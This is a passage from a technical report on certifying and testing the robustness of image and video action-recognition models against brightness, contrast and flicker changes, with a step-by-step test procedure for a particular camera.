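Here p_A is a lower limit on the leading class's average probability, p_B is an upper limit on the runner-up's, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 30 levels, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the safe range extends about 38 levels in either direction. For a combined range of brightness and contrast, *TSS* needs to check only two corners.

The calculation assumes that successive changes add up, so that an offset of 20 followed by one of 30 equals an offset of 50, but this fails when values are clipped. The guarantee applies to the averaged classifier, not the original network. It holds only with high probability because the software estimates the averages from a limited number of copies.

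A certificate can also cover changes that no formula describes well. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) includes work on certifying image classifiers against real-world shifts, with tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### Extending certificates to video

Semantify-NN and *TSS* report results for still images. No published method appears to have certified an action recognition model for a joint range of brightness and contrast. The closest example for video is the brightness guarantee for the hammer-throw clip.

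If the changes in brightness and contrast stay constant through a clip, a certificate still has to cover only two settings. Verifying a video model is harder than verifying an image model because the network and its input are larger, so the verifier has to calculate bounds for far more units. Averaging predictions over randomly altered copies of the clip avoids that calculation but requires running the model many times.

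Flicker adds one brightness setting per frame. With 32 frames, the range has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, corners. The two-class model does not need to check them individually. If each frame's offset can be at most B levels in either direction and no pixel clips, the lowest possible margin is

original margin − B × Σ|Wₜ|

where Wₜ is the sum of the weights for frame t. Suppose the original margin is 1 and two frames have weight sums of −0.1 and 0.1. With a limit of 4 levels, the worst margin is 1 − 4 × 0.2 = 0.2. With a limit of 6 it is −0.2.

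In principle, the *TSS* calculation also extends to flicker. If the software draws a separate random offset for each of 32 frames, with the same σ and probabilities as before, the safe range for arbitrary flicker is 38 ÷ √32, or about 7 levels per frame. In practice, the probabilities would likely be worse, because random flicker can confuse a video model more than constant brightening does.

### A test procedure for a particular camera

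An operator can measure most of these effects without special software. The test needs several hundred labelled clips from the camera in use, covering every action that matters. The operator should change the brightness and contrast of the decoded frames before resizing and normalisation, then limit the values to the valid range and round them as the real system would.

A first sweep could use 13 brightness offsets from −60 to 60 and 13 contrast factors from 0.2 to 1.4. That gives 169 combinations, including the original. With 500 clips, the model labels 84,500 versions, which takes a little over two hours at a tenth of a second each. If labels change between neighbouring settings, a finer sweep around those settings will locate the change more precisely.

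For each combination, the operator should record accuracy and how many labels change from right to wrong, from wrong to right, and from one wrong class to another. The share of clips that the model labels correctly at all 169 settings is an upper limit on its worst-case accuracy over the range. Results for each action also matter because a good average can hide an action that the model gets wrong whenever the picture gets darker.

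The next test varies the settings within a video. The patterns below all add an average of 20 brightness levels, so if no pixel values are clipped, any difference in the results comes from the timing.

| Pattern | Offsets over eight frames | What it roughly imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 20 in every frame | Exposure that is slightly too high |
| Ramp | 6, 10, 14, 18, 22, 26, 30, 34 | Slow automatic adjustment |
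| Step | 0, 0, 0, 0, 40, 40, 40, 40 | A lamp switching on |
| Alternation | 0, 40, 0, 40, 0, 40, 0, 40 | Rapid flicker |

The operator can vary the contrast factor in the same way, for example by comparing a constant factor of 0.8 with one that alternates between 0.6 and 1.0. The changes have to follow the video's original frame rate. If the model takes every second frame, the alternating factor becomes constant.

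Synthetic changes then need to be checked against the real camera. The operator can film the same actions with the exposure time locked at the normal value, half of it and double it, and then with automatic exposure, under each kind of lighting on the site. Two cameras side by side can record the same performance under different settings, as in the fog recordings. With one camera, people have to repeat the actions, which will change some labels even if the settings stay the same. Filming everything twice at the normal setting measures how often this happens. If 6% of labels change between two normal recordings and 15% change at half the exposure time, the shorter exposure accounts for roughly 9 percentage points of the changes.

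Paired recordings also make the result more precise. Suppose 30 of 500 clips go from right to wrong and 10 go from wrong to right, a net loss of 4 percentage points. Chance could shift that figure by about 2.5 points in either direction. With two unrelated sets of 500 clips and accuracy near 70%, chance could shift the difference by nearly 6 points, which is enough to hide the loss.

The same tests can show whether a safeguard works. An operator who retrains the model with augmentation or on frames from the camera should keep some clips and lighting conditions out of training, and test the model on both ordinary and altered video. Tests of test-time adaptation need recordings in their original order, including quiet periods and long runs of one activity.

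The sweep results can also be the basis for a simple alarm. If labels become unreliable below a certain contrast, the system can measure the mean and standard deviation of each clip's pixels and send clips outside the tested range to a person. The alarm will not catch every error, because two clips with the same contrast can have very different margins.
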